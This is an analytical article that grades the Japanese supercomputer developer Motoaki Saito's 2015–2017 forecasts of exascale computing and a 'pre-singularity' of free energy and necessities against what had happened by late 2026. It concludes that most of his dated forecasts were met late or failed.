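# Motoaki Saito's exascale and pre-singularity forecasts judged against what happened

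## What Saito predicted, and how to make it checkable

Motoaki Saito (齊藤元章, born in 1968) is a Japanese physician who became a supercomputer developer and founded the chip company PEZY Computing. Between 2015 and 2017 he forecast that supercomputers a hundred times faster than Japan's flagship would arrive by 2020, a date he soon moved up to 2018. He said these machines would bring about a "pre-singularity", his word for a society in which energy, food, clothing and housing are free and nobody has to work. He expected a full singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses humanity's and goes on to improve itself, by about 2030. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea, had predicted it for 2045. As of December 2026, most of Saito's dates have passed, but the 2030 date has not.

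Saito began as a radiologist, and by 2015 he had spent 20 years developing complex hardware, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a conference report in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. He founded PEZY in 2010; its name combines the prefixes peta, exa, zetta and yotta, each a thousand times the one before. Its sister companies were UltraMemory (2013), which stacked memory chips, ExaScaler (2014), which cooled whole machines by immersing them in liquid, and Deep Insights (June 2016), which was to design a processor for AI. The group built its first supercomputer in seven months and its second in four, and in 2015 its machines took the top three places on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by speed per watt. Tsuruho (2016), in *人工知能の未来* ("The future of artificial intelligence"), compared this with the K computer, Japan's flagship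 of 2011, which had taken more than five years and over 100 billion yen. The Cabinet Office's *2030年展望と改革タスクフォース委員名簿*, a membership list from October 2016, includes Saito on a task force on Japan's outlook for 2030. Because the Green500 ranks efficiency, topping it is weak evidence that a company of 26 people can build, and pay for, a machine of the largest size.

Saito's first book on the subject, "The Impact of Exascale" (エクサスケールの衝撃), came out in 2015. *プレ・シンギュラリティ* ("The Pre-Singularity") followed in January 2017, but Japan's National Diet Library catalogues it as a retitled abridgement of the first book, so it should not count as an independent forecast. In November 2017, Saito and the economist Tomohiro Inoue published *人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか*, which asks whether AI will bring capitalism to an end. Its subtitle pairs an "economic singularity" with a "social singularity".

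### The units

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 of these and an exaflop 10^18. "Exascale" means at least one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, usually measured with Linpack, a benchmark that times how long the machine takes to solve a huge system of linear equations. The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by Linpack speed twice a year.

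The K computer reached about 10.5 petaflops on Linpack, so Saito's favourite yardstick, "100 times K", comes to about 1.05 exaflops. Aoki (2025), in *FugakuNEXT Project*, gives K 11 petaflops, which is its theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every processor were busy all the time. The gap is small for K, but a machine can have a theoretical peak above an exaflop and still score below one on Linpack, so forecasts have to be judged by a single measure. K's successor, Fugaku, had the working name "Post-K".

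The number format matters even more. Simulations usually need 64 bits per number, while AI training runs on 16 bits or fewer, which the same hardware handles much faster. Saito gave figures for a future chip, the PEZY-SC4, in *日本独自技術によりプレ・シンギュラリティ、シンギュラリティ実現を目指す、研究開発型ベンチャー企業群の取り組み* (2017), his slides for a symposium on 7 March 2017 about reaching the pre-singularity and the singularity with Japanese technology. He listed 52.5 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) at 64 bits and 210 at 16 bits, so an exaflop would take about 19,000 chips at 64 bits and about 4,800 at 16 bits. Since 2019 a separate ranking, HPL-MxP, has covered the half-precision (16-bit) arithmetic common in AI, according to MEXT's *「富岳」の次世代となる新たなフラッグシップシステムの開発・整備* (2024), a briefing by Japan's science ministry. Saito measured his forecasts against K's 64-bit speed, so only 64-bit exaflops count towards them.

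Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, not the number per second. An exaflop machine running at full speed for a day performs 10^18 × 86,400, or roughly 8.6 × 10^22, operations.

### Fixing the dates

The Tokyo talk is the easiest to place. Saito gave it on 29 September 2015 at a WIRED Japan conference that drew over 600 people, according to the first part of Dentsu-ho's report. Dentsu-ho gives the exascale date as part of the introduction by Takuya Matsuda, a Kobe University astrophysicist who ran a discussion group on the singularity, so it is somewhat unclear whether the words were Saito's or Matsuda's. The date itself is less doubtful, because Tsuruho attributes the same claim, 100 times K by 2020, to the PEZY group, and Matsuda repeated it in University Journal, a newspaper for schools.

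Saito's boldest predicted dates come from an interview with Kentaro Watanabe. It survives as a repost on a personal blog, on the page *The future of technology テクノロジーが語る未来 エネルギー、衣食住も無料化!?*, dated 30 September 2021. The interview itself must be older, because in it Saito predicts what will happen in 2018.

The text itself gives a better date for the conversation, which must fall between June and December 2016. Saito calls the detection of gravitational waves one of the year's great scientific events, with announcements in March and June of "this year". Physicists announced the first detection in February 2016 and the second that June, so he was a month out on the first, but the year is certain. He also says he has just set up a company to build an AI engine, which fits the founding of Deep Insights in June.

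The same blog page has an article with Saito's fullest description of the pre-singularity. It says that Shoubu, a computer his group built with the research institute RIKEN, had topped three Green500 lists in a row, including the latest. Shoubu first led the list in mid-2015, so its third win came in June 2016, and the article most likely dates from between then and the next list in November.

The 2015 book's timetable comes second-hand from the interview. Watanabe summarised it as exascale by 2020 and the pre-singularity ten years later, and Saito accepted the summary before calling it a bit old.

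The interview's headings can mislead readers about when Saito expected the pre-singularity. The Japanese heading puts it five years away, which from 2016 would mean 2021. Saito never gave that year, and said only that it would probably take less than five years from the arrival of exascale. The blog's English version garbles the heading further, into "5 years after the arrival of presingularity".

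| Said in | Due | Claim | Condition | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (book) | 2020 | An exascale computer exists | None given | "Will probably" exist | Interview in *The future of technology* |
| 2015 (book) | About 2030 | Pre-singularity | Ten years after exascale | Stated flatly | Interview in *The future of technology* |
| September 2015 | 2020 | A computer 100 times faster than K | Sufficient funding | "Could be built" | Dentsu-ho |
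| September 2015 | 2021 | Performance 1,126 trillion times that of the first microprocessor (1971) | The pace of 1971–2011 continues | Extrapolation | Dentsu-ho |
| September 2015 | 2025 | Pre-singularity ("within the next decade") | Next-generation supercomputers | Stated flatly | Dentsu-ho |
| 2016 (interview) | 2018 | An exascale computer exists | None given | "I think" | *The future of technology* |
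| 2016 (interview) | 2019–2020 | China starts up three different systems, in context exascale ones | None given | Reported as China's plan | *The future of technology* |
| 2016 (interview) | 2018, 2019 | His AI engine, 1,000 times faster than those of 2016, is finished; it starts work with a supercomputer a year later | His own company delivers | Stated as an aim | *The future of technology* |
| 2016 (interview) | Within five years of exascale | Pre-singularity | Exascale arrives | "Probably" | *The future of technology* |
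| 2016 (interview) | 2025 | Pre-singularity | Public understanding spreads and the government backs it from the top | "Considerable" possibility | *The future of technology* |
| 2016 (interview and article) | 2030 | Singularity | Follows the pre-singularity | "I think"; "around 2030" in the article | *The future of technology* |
| 2016 (article) | 2021–2026 | Small fusion reactors on the market (in 5 to 10 years) | None given | Hearsay | *The future of technology* |
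| March 2017 | 2017 | His group reaches 100 petaflops | None given | "Technically" possible | Saito's slides |
| March 2017 | 2018 | His group passes one exaflop | None given | "Technically" possible; aims to be first in the world | Saito's slides |
| March 2017 | 2020 | One tower-sized server delivers 100 petaflops | The PEZY-SC4 chip is ready | Product plan | Saito's slides |

In about a year, Saito moved his forecast date for exascale two years earlier and his date for the pre-singularity five years earlier than in his book. He told Watanabe that AI had advanced much faster than he expected when he wrote the book, which was mainly about hardware. He now pictured a loop in which an AI engine proposes vast numbers of hypotheses and an exascale computer tests them by simulation. The 2017 slides list Post-K, the national project, as an exaflop machine due in 2022, so a group of small companies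 was proposing to beat it by four years.

Saito's dates rest on the assumption that performance doubles every year. He told the Tokyo audience that performance had risen a trillionfold between 1971 and 2011 and would reach 1,126 trillion times its 1971 level by 2021. Those figures are 2^40 and 2^50, rounded, which is what forty and fifty years of annual doubling would produce.

Saito never attaches a probability to a date. Phrases like "I think" and "considerable possibility" can't be scored with the formulas used in forecasting tournaments, which reward a correct forecast made at 90% more than one made at 60%. These hedges can only soften a qualitative verdict, so a miss on the pre-singularity by 2025, which he hedged twice, should count less against him than a miss on exascale in 2018.

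### Two meanings of "pre-singularity"

Saito's pre-singularity is a change in society. He uses the phrase "social singularity" in the subtitle of his January 2017 book and in his slides. In the 2016 article, he predicts that energy will become free first, followed by food, clothing and housing. People will no longer need to work to eat, money will lose its purpose, and wars over resources will stop. He also predicts an end to ageing. He expects supercomputers and AI to bring about these changes, but a faster computer or a cleverer program alone would not count as a pre-singularity in this sense.

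Discussions of the singularity in Japan also use the word for a technical milestone on Matsuda's timetable, human-level AI around 2029. Matsuda took the year from Kurzweil, but his description of the milestone changed. In *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, Matsuda (2014) predicted that AI would become conscious around that time. At the 2015 conference, he spoke of an AI with human-level intelligence that could pass the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person.

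Matsuda's milestone could arrive without Saito's if an AI matched people at every intellectual task while households still paid for electricity and rent. Citing the AI of 2026 as proof that Saito's pre-singularity came on time therefore confuses the two meanings, as does citing the survival of rent and wages as evidence against Matsuda's date.

### The marking rule

Each prediction gets one of five marks, as things stand in December 2026:

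- Met: the event happened, as worded, by the end of the year named.
- Met late: it happened after that year but by December 2026.
- Failed: the year has passed and the event has not happened.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies after December 2026.
- Too vague to judge: the wording gives no event or condition that an outsider could check.

Judging Saito's forecasts requires setting the tests in advance. Exascale counts as reached when a working machine performs at least one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, normally on Linpack. The pre-singularity counts as reached when, in at least one country, energy and necessities are free and nobody needs to work for a living. These conditions are the core of Saito's description, and the test does not require the end of ageing, money or war. This second test is deliberately generous to Saito so that a failure would be hard to dispute.

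The condition "with sufficient funding" is harder to check. Saito named no sum, at least in Dentsu-ho's account, so he could blame any miss on a lack of money. That makes the conditional claim too vague to judge, so the date itself, exascale by 2020, gets a separate grade. "Technically possible" would also let him excuse a miss, so it is fairer to test the aim he wrote beside it, which was to run the world's first exaflop machine.

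Calendar forecasts, which name a year, also need to be scored separately from conditional forecasts, which name a delay after another event. In the interview, Saito expected exascale in 2018 and a pre-singularity less than five years later, which implies 2023 at the latest. But the TOP500 had no exascale machine until 2022. Five years from then is 2027, so the conditional forecast is not yet due, while the implied date of 2023 and the stated date of 2025 have both passed. With the book's ten-year delay, the deadline moves from 2030 to 2032. A single score for the whole chain would either count Saito's error about the machines again as an error about society, or excuse a social forecast because the machines were late, even though he had given that forecast its own year.

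## When exascale machines arrived

In May 2022, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass an exaflop, scoring 1.102 exaflops on Linpack. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) called it "the first true exascale machine". Frontier reached that score 17 months after the deadline in Saito's book (the end of 2020) and almost three and a half years after the deadline in his interview (the end of 2018).

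Saito's exascale forecast is more accurate if low-precision arithmetic counts, because Japan's Fugaku passed an exaflop that way in 2020. A Chinese machine reportedly reached an exaflop in March 2021, so the forecast is also somewhat more accurate if unranked machines count.

### Fugaku and low precision

Fugaku entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2020 with 415.5 petaflops, according to RIKEN (2020), which hosts it. That run did not include all of its processors. The complete machine scores 442 petaflops, 42 times the K computer's score. Tuning could not have raised this to an exaflop, because Fugaku's theoretical peak at 64 bits was only 514 petaflops, according to a review by TOP500 cofounder Jack Dongarra quoted by Data Center Dynamics. Dongarra put the 16-bit peak at 2.15 exaflops.

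FOSSlife's *Japan's Fugaku System Tops Latest Supercomputer List* reported that Fugaku also scored 1.42 exaflops on HPL-AI, now called HPL-MxP. HPL-AI solves the same kind of equations as Linpack, but the machine does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. That accuracy is a fair argument for counting the score. But many simulations can't use this method, and dividing 1.42 exaflops by K's 64-bit score, which gives 135, compares mostly low-precision arithmetic with 64-bit arithmetic.

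HPCG, a companion benchmark to Linpack, is a harsher test. It imitates programs that spend much of their time moving data, and the best score on it in 2026 is 22 petaflops. Fugaku still beats Frontier on HPCG, 16.00 petaflops to 14.05. 64-bit Linpack is therefore a test of middling difficulty, since no machine is close to exascale on HPCG.

### The unranked Chinese machines

*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, a report by the trade site The Next Platform, cited an anonymous source for a March 2021 Linpack run in which China's Sunway OceanLight reached 1.05 exaflops, 100 times the K computer's speed. David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave the same figure at a supercomputing conference later that year. He also gave a figure of 1.3 exaflops for a second machine, Tianhe-3, but had heard it only two days earlier, Data Center Dynamics reported.

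The operators never submitted either result to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* reported that some observers thought the operators wanted to protect their suppliers from American sanctions. It also questioned whether the published OceanLight work used 64-bit arithmetic. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that without benchmark runs "their performance remains a mystery" (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) therefore noted that some people might quibble with calling Frontier the first exascale machine.

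The Chinese reports are probably right. Linpack is a 64-bit test, so a genuine run would remove the doubt about precision. The trade site HPCwire said that several sources backed Kahaner's main figures, but those sources may all rely on the same few people. Counting OceanLight would only cut Saito's miss on the 2020 date from 17 months to three, so both of his calendar forecasts for an exascale machine, 2018 and 2020, are "met late".

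Only five machines on the TOP500 list had reached an exaflop by November 2026, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) in the Russian computing magazine Открытые системы. The speeds below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which covers the June list. The order was the same in November.

| Machine | Country | Linpack speed (exaflops) | Times K | On the list as exascale |
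|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 209 | June 2026 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 172 | November 2024 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 129 | May 2022 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 96 | By November 2025 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 95 | November 2025 |

Aurora and JUPITER count as exascale but still fall slightly short of 100 times K.

### The growth arithmetic

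Saito's 2018 date follows from his assumption of yearly doubling, though he may have reached it another way. A hundredfold gain takes log₂(100), or 6.64, doublings, and 6.64 years after K's November 2011 score is the middle of 2018.

The June 2018 list came out almost exactly when that curve reaches 100 times K's speed. Oak Ridge's Summit was the fastest machine on it, at 122.3 petaflops, according to TechCentral.ie's *IBM ends China’s five-year reign atop supercomputer rankings* (2018). That is about 12 times K's speed, so Saito's curve was too high by a factor of nearly nine.

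Frontier's 1.102 exaflops was 105 times K's speed. That is 6.7 doublings in 10.5 years, or about one every 19 months. Over a decade, that rate multiplies speed by about 80, compared with 1,024 for doubling every 12 months.

Growth in the speed of the fastest machines has since slowed further. LineShine is almost exactly twice as fast as Frontier was in May 2022, a doubling that took four years. If speed had doubled every year since K, the fastest machine in November 2026 would run at about 344 exaflops, 157 times LineShine's speed. Even the best score on HPL-MxP, which allows low-precision arithmetic, is far below that, at 16.7 exaflops for El Capitan.

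Saito's 1,126-trillionfold projection for 2021 fails for the same reason. Ten doublings from K's speed in 2011 would have reached 10.8 exaflops, but Fugaku, which led the list in 2021, was only 42 times as fast as K.

Saito could have foreseen some of this. When he showed his slides in March 2017, the fastest ranked machine was China's Sunway TaihuLight, at 93 petaflops. That was about nine times as fast as K had been more than five years earlier, whereas doubling every year would have made it 40 times as fast. To reach an exaflop by the end of 2018, the record had to rise more than tenfold in 21 months. Saito was counting on his own company to provide that sudden acceleration.

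### What slowed the growth

Electricity is the easiest limit to quantify. A machine's power draw is its speed divided by its efficiency. Saito's slides give 6.7 gigaflops per watt for systems built on the first PEZY-SC chip, and at that efficiency an exaflop needs about 149 megawatts. It needs 68 megawatts at Fugaku's 14.7 gigaflops per watt, and 19 megawatts at the 52.23 gigaflops per watt that Frontier achieved in 2022. Frontier's cooling plant could handle 40 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World*, so an exaflop machine with Fugaku's efficiency would have needed a larger plant than Frontier's.

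The latest doubling in speed came from using more power. LineShine runs at 52.07 gigaflops per watt, about the same as Frontier in 2022, and draws 42.2 megawatts, while Frontier's Linpack run needed about 21. LineShine may be an unfair comparison because it uses custom Chinese processors and no graphics chips. But El Capitan, with newer American chips, reaches 60.94 gigaflops per watt, only 17 percent better than Frontier's first score.

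Efficiency has become harder to improve because engineers have little room left to lower chip voltages. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly in proportion to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking a circuit cuts the capacitance, and for decades engineers could lower the voltage as well. Voltage is now close to the level where transistors switch too slowly or unreliably.

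Saito's roadmap relied on lower voltage for much of its efficiency gain. He planned to cut the core voltage from 0.9 volts in the PEZY-SC to 0.55 in the PEZY-SC4, while raising the chip's efficiency from 15 to 82 gigaflops per watt, a gain of 5.5 times. The voltage cut would contribute (0.9/0.55)², or about 2.7 times, and smaller circuits and better design would have to supply the other factor of two. Saito acknowledged the end of Moore's law, the trend of packing more transistors onto a chip, and listed it as one reason engineers would need the next supercomputers to design the ones after them.

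A builder without the newest chips can still reach exascale by using more of the older ones, if it can pay for the extra hardware and electricity. China's OceanLight used 14-nanometre processors, a generation or more behind the best available, and China accepted a bigger power bill as a result, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The site assumed twice as many cabinets as the previous Sunway system when it estimated how such a machine might work.

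Money is harder to separate from the other two limits. At K's price per petaflop, an exaflop machine would have cost over 10 trillion yen. The price of computing had to fall enormously before any government would pay for one.

Since 2022, supercomputer builders have also had to compete with AI companies for hardware. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the drop to AI data centres taking up new equipment. That may help explain the slow growth after Frontier, but not why Saito's 2018 and 2020 dates had already passed.

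These slowdowns have precedents. Top speeds have grown at a remarkably steady rate over three decades, despite some difficult periods, including one in the 1990s when the industry fell behind the trend, according to The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022). Saito was right to expect exponential growth but wrong about the rate.

### The other forecasts in the March 2017 slides

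In his slides, Saito forecast that Post-K would arrive in 2022 and run 100 times as fast as the K computer. The machine, named Fugaku, arrived two years early but fell short of the forecast on 64-bit Linpack, where it reached less than half the predicted speed.

Saito promised that the PEZY-SC4, a 5-nanometre chip with about 16,000 cores, would arrive in 2020 with an efficiency of 100 gigaflops per watt. That is the headline figure in his slides, but their roadmap table gives 82 for the chip and 60 for a complete system. No ranked machine had reached 100 by June 2026, when the leader of the Green500, a French system named KAIROS, achieved 73.28. Other makers have passed 60. The SC4 forecast failed, and the roadmap had slipped by years, since in December 2024 PEZY Computing was still announcing trials of a genome-analysis system built on the SC4's predecessor, the PEZY-SC3.

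Saito's forecast of a 2020 tower server with 100 petaflops in a single unit also failed, and it was never realistic. He planned to build the server from 100-teraflop circuit boards that drew 1,000 watts each. It would have needed 1,000 boards, which together would draw a megawatt. Liquid cooling removes heat well, but a megawatt is the supply for a small data centre, and even at KAIROS's efficiency the server would draw 1.4 megawatts.

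Saito also forecast how many Chinese systems would be on the TOP500. China had 37 in June 2015 and 168 a year later, and he expected over 200 in June 2017 and over 300 in June 2018. The growth had nearly stopped by the time he spoke. The November 2016 list, on the same slide, had 171 Chinese systems. China's count fell to about 160 in June 2017, rose to a little over 200 in June 2018, and has never reached 300. The forecast of over 200 is "met late" and the forecast of over 300 failed.

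In November 2026 China had 18 systems on the list, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163. The count is a poor measure of how much computing China has, because owners choose whether to enter their machines. China now has the fastest system on the list, LineShine, whose debut ended years of Chinese absence from the ranking, according to James (2026) in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Saito treated the number of entries as a sign of national strength, which worked in 2017 but no longer does.

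### What became of Saito's machines

Saito's group did build one very large computer, Gyoukou, which used the PEZY-SC2 chip. It ranked fourth in the world and first in Japan on the November 2017 TOP500 list, and fifth on the Green500. Its makers announced the rankings jointly with JAMSTEC, the Japanese marine and earth science agency that housed the machine at its Yokohama institute, in *スーパーコンピュータシステム「Gyoukou（暁光）」がスパコンランキングTOP500で国内1位（世界4位）・Green500で世界5位を同時に獲得* (2017). This was an impressive result for a group of companies with about a hundred employees.

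Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, on 5 December 2017 on suspicion of defrauding a government agency of ¥431 million in subsidies, The Japan Times (2017) reported. In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Suzuki to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for fraud involving about ¥653 million, and concluded that he had colluded with Saito, who was still on trial, according to The Japan Times (2018).

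According to WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges*, ExaScaler, the group's cooling company, announced in April 2018 that JAMSTEC had ended the Gyoukou contract and that ExaScaler had to remove the machine as soon as possible. By June Gyoukou was no longer on the TOP500 list. PEZY survived, as the genome system shows. In June 2025 it also announced that its chips supported PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and one of its engineers spoke at the Hot Chips conference that year.

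The arrests came just before the year in which Saito hoped to pass an exaflop, but they don't fully explain the missed target, because his group was already far behind. Saito had said that 100 petaflops was technically possible in 2017. Three weeks before the arrests, Gyoukou had reached only about 19 petaflops (Feldman, 2017, *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*), and nothing suggests that the group was about to close the gap in December.

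The chip was efficient. A smaller PEZY-SC2 machine, still on the TOP500 list in November 2018, delivered 1.06 petaflops from 60.4 kilowatts. That is about 17.5 gigaflops per watt, better than the 15 Saito had planned for systems of that generation. The difficulty was scaling it up to an exaflop. At that efficiency, an exaflop machine would draw 57 megawatts, more than LineShine does in 2026. It would be 52 times as fast as Gyoukou and, at the planned 4.1 teraflops per chip, would need some 244,000 chips even if every one ran at its theoretical peak.

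The PEZY-SC3 would have made the task less unrealistic. By Saito's figures, about 46,000 of those chips and 25 megawatts would have been enough. But the plan needed funding, a new 7-nanometre chip in mass production and a very large building, all by the end of 2018. The fraud case probably explains why the group didn't build a bigger Gyoukou, but the group would almost certainly have missed the 2018 date anyway. It missed both of its speed targets, 100 petaflops in 2017 and an exaflop in 2018.

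### How official targets compared

Government planners were more cautious than Saito, though not always right. Japan's allowed until 2022 for an exaflop, and Fugaku still fell short.

China's planners came closer. In the 2016 interview, Saito reported that China would start up three exascale systems in 2019 and 2020. After the prototype of the Sunway machine, OceanLight, was built, Yang Meihong, the director of the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, expected the full system in "the second half of 2020 or the first half of 2021", according to TOP500. OceanLight's reported run in March 2021 falls inside that window. China had no known exascale machine by the end of 2020. If the reports about the two unranked machines are right, it had three by 2026 (OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and LineShine), and the forecast Saito passed on is "met late".

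The 2020 date in Saito's book was therefore only slightly early by the standards of the time, and China's engineers thought they might meet it. But the 2018 date was two years before even Yang's earliest estimate.

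## Whether a pre-singularity followed

Since May 2022, scientists have had a machine as fast as the one Saito asked for, but no country has become the society he described. People everywhere still pay for electricity, food and rent, and most have to work to afford them, so his forecast of 2025 was wrong. His idea of a scientific loop between AI and supercomputers was more accurate. Part of that loop exists, though its biggest successes so far have relied little on simulation.

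### The chain

Saito set out the route to a pre-singularity in a 2016 article, reposted in *The future of technology テクノロジーが語る未来 エネルギー、衣食住も無料化!?*. Nearly everything in it depends on cheap fusion power. Fusion is judged here against its own deadline, and the other predictions are judged against 2025.

| Link | How Saito expected it to happen | Test | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fusion reactors | A computer 100 times as fast as K finishes the commercial simulations in a few months | Someone sells one by the end of 2026 | Not yet due, by a few weeks, but will fail |
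| Free energy | Fusion, helped by artificial photosynthesis and heat storage | Households in one country pay nothing for power | Failed |
| Free food and clothing | Free power makes indoor farms cheap, and surplus oil becomes fibre | Staple foods and basic clothes cost nothing | Failed |
| Free housing | Indoor farms release farmland for building | Homes outside prime areas cost nothing | Failed |
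| No work or money | Necessities are free | Nobody needs to earn a living | Failed |
| No wars over resources | Nothing is left to fight over | Such wars stop | Failed |
| No ageing | Computers analyse proteins and metabolism quickly | The risk of death stops rising with age | Failed, if the 2025 date covers it |

### Fusion

Saito's predicted sequence fails at fusion, the first step after the computer itself. By August 2026 only one machine had achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post for the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, is a laser laboratory, not a power plant. Its net gain is measured only against the laser energy that reaches the fuel, and the lasers draw far more electricity than that.

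CFS's demonstration reactor, SPARC, was "about 80% complete" that month, and experts disagreed about how soon fusion could become commercial, as Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. Another developer, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Even the most hopeful developer's date therefore falls outside Saito's window of 2021 to 2026.

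In his slides, Saito proposed building an entire fusion reactor inside a supercomputer and refining it through repeated simulation. Other experts had similar ambitions. The US Exascale Computing Project, for instance, funded WDMApp, software to model a whole fusion plasma. But a simulation can only be trusted as far as experiments have confirmed its physics. In 2026 CFS published papers predicting that its planned power plant, ARC, would produce more electricity than it consumed. Some researchers replied that only results from a working reactor could validate those predictions, and that big engineering problems remained (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*).

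The history of fusion also suggests that computing speed was not the main bottleneck. Plasma temperature and density rose about tenfold per decade as physicists built successive machines, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies' slides *10年後に実用化って本当なの？* ("Will it really be practical in ten years?", 2024). The slides attribute the failure of TFTR, an American machine, to its small size. Its best Q, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, was 0.3, and breaking even takes 1. Saito was counting on small reactors, but the Japan Science and Technology Agency still listed shrinking large devices as a challenge in a magazine interview about its fusion programme, which looks ahead to 2050 (JST, 2025).

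Better magnets have done more than faster computers to make small fusion reactors plausible. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. Simulation helps engineers use such magnets well, but the magnets still have to be manufactured, and simulation doesn't show how a reactor wall holds up after years of neutron bombardment.

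### Energy, food and housing

Working fusion reactors would not make electricity free, because the reactors would be expensive even though the fuel would be cheap. Sunlight and wind cost nothing, but people still pay for solar and wind power because somebody has to build the panels, turbines and cables.

In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) found that price shocks were reducing consumption in price-sensitive markets, which could not happen if energy were free.

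Computing has added to the demand for power. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026), or as much as some 2,600 machines like Frontier would use running all year. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would need about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that their carbon emissions would rise by 70 percent, mainly because of AI. Data centres still use only about 2 percent of the world's electricity, so they are not the main reason it costs money, but so far AI has made power scarcer.

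Saito was right that electricity is a large part of why indoor farms grow lettuce and not wheat. For a rough estimate, suppose a good LED delivers 3 micromoles of light per joule, wheat turns each mole of light into a gram of dry plant, and 45 percent of the plant is grain. A kilogram of grain then takes about 200 kilowatt-hours of lighting, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $20, many times the market price of wheat. Growing 150 kilograms a year for each person, well over half of a normal diet, would take 30,000 kilowatt-hours per person. That is nearly four times Japan's present electricity use per person, not counting cooling. Saito's farms would therefore need a vastly larger power supply as well as free electricity.

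The UN food agencies' *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025* estimates that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024. That was 8.2 percent of the world's population, down from 8.7 percent in 2022. The report also estimates that 2.6 billion people could not afford a healthy diet. Clothing, too, would still cost money even if the cotton or oil were free, because someone would have to pay for the spinning, sewing and shipping.

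Saito forecast that land for housing would become free, except in prime locations. He said that flat land makes up 17 percent of Japan, with homes on 5 percent and farms on 12, so moving farms into towers would multiply the land for housing by 3.4. Japan already had about 9 million empty homes in its 2023 housing survey, and some rural ones sell for almost nothing. City dwellers still pay rent because they want to live near jobs, schools and other people. Much of the housing problem is in the prime locations that Saito excluded.

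### Work, war and ageing

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally dismiss each month. The count probably understates AI's effect, because it leaves out people whom companies never hired. But even mass unemployment would not fulfil Saito's prediction that people would no longer need jobs, because people who lose their jobs still need an income.

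War has also continued. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) refers to an energy crisis stemming from the Middle East conflict. Saito's forecast contains a sensible idea, the milder claim in JST's interview that fusion fuel from seawater could remove one cause of conflict. Saito went much further, suggesting that AI could create a virus that would make large nuclear arsenals a danger to their owners, until no state or organisation kept any, but nine states still have nuclear weapons.

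No treatment has stopped ageing in people, even though AI has made predicting protein structures far easier. Life expectancy in Japan barely changed between 2016 and 2024, going from 87.14 to 87.13 years for women and from 80.98 to 81.09 for men. The pandemic held these figures down, and a treatment discovered today would take years to affect them.

Saito's main example of halted ageing was also a poor one. He described a woman who at 20 still had the body of an 18-month-old, with no genetic or congenital abnormality, and thought that faster computers could explain why she did not age. In *Epigenetic age analysis of children who seem to evade aging* (2015), Walker and colleagues had already tested the blood of children with a similar condition, using chemical marks on DNA that change with age. They found that the children's blood was ageing normally, although their bodies had failed to develop.

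### The hypothesis loop

The most original part of Saito's forecast was a loop in which AI would generate hypotheses and simulations would test them. He expected many of the hypotheses to be too complex for people to understand, and perhaps one in 100 or one in 10,000 to survive. He thought the loop would eventually verify a unified theory of nature's four forces. His 2017 slides added a third component, a quantum neural network for finding the best combination among many options.

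Saito wanted to start the loop in 2019. That forecast failed because no exascale computer existed that year, and nothing suggests that his company had finished the AI engine.

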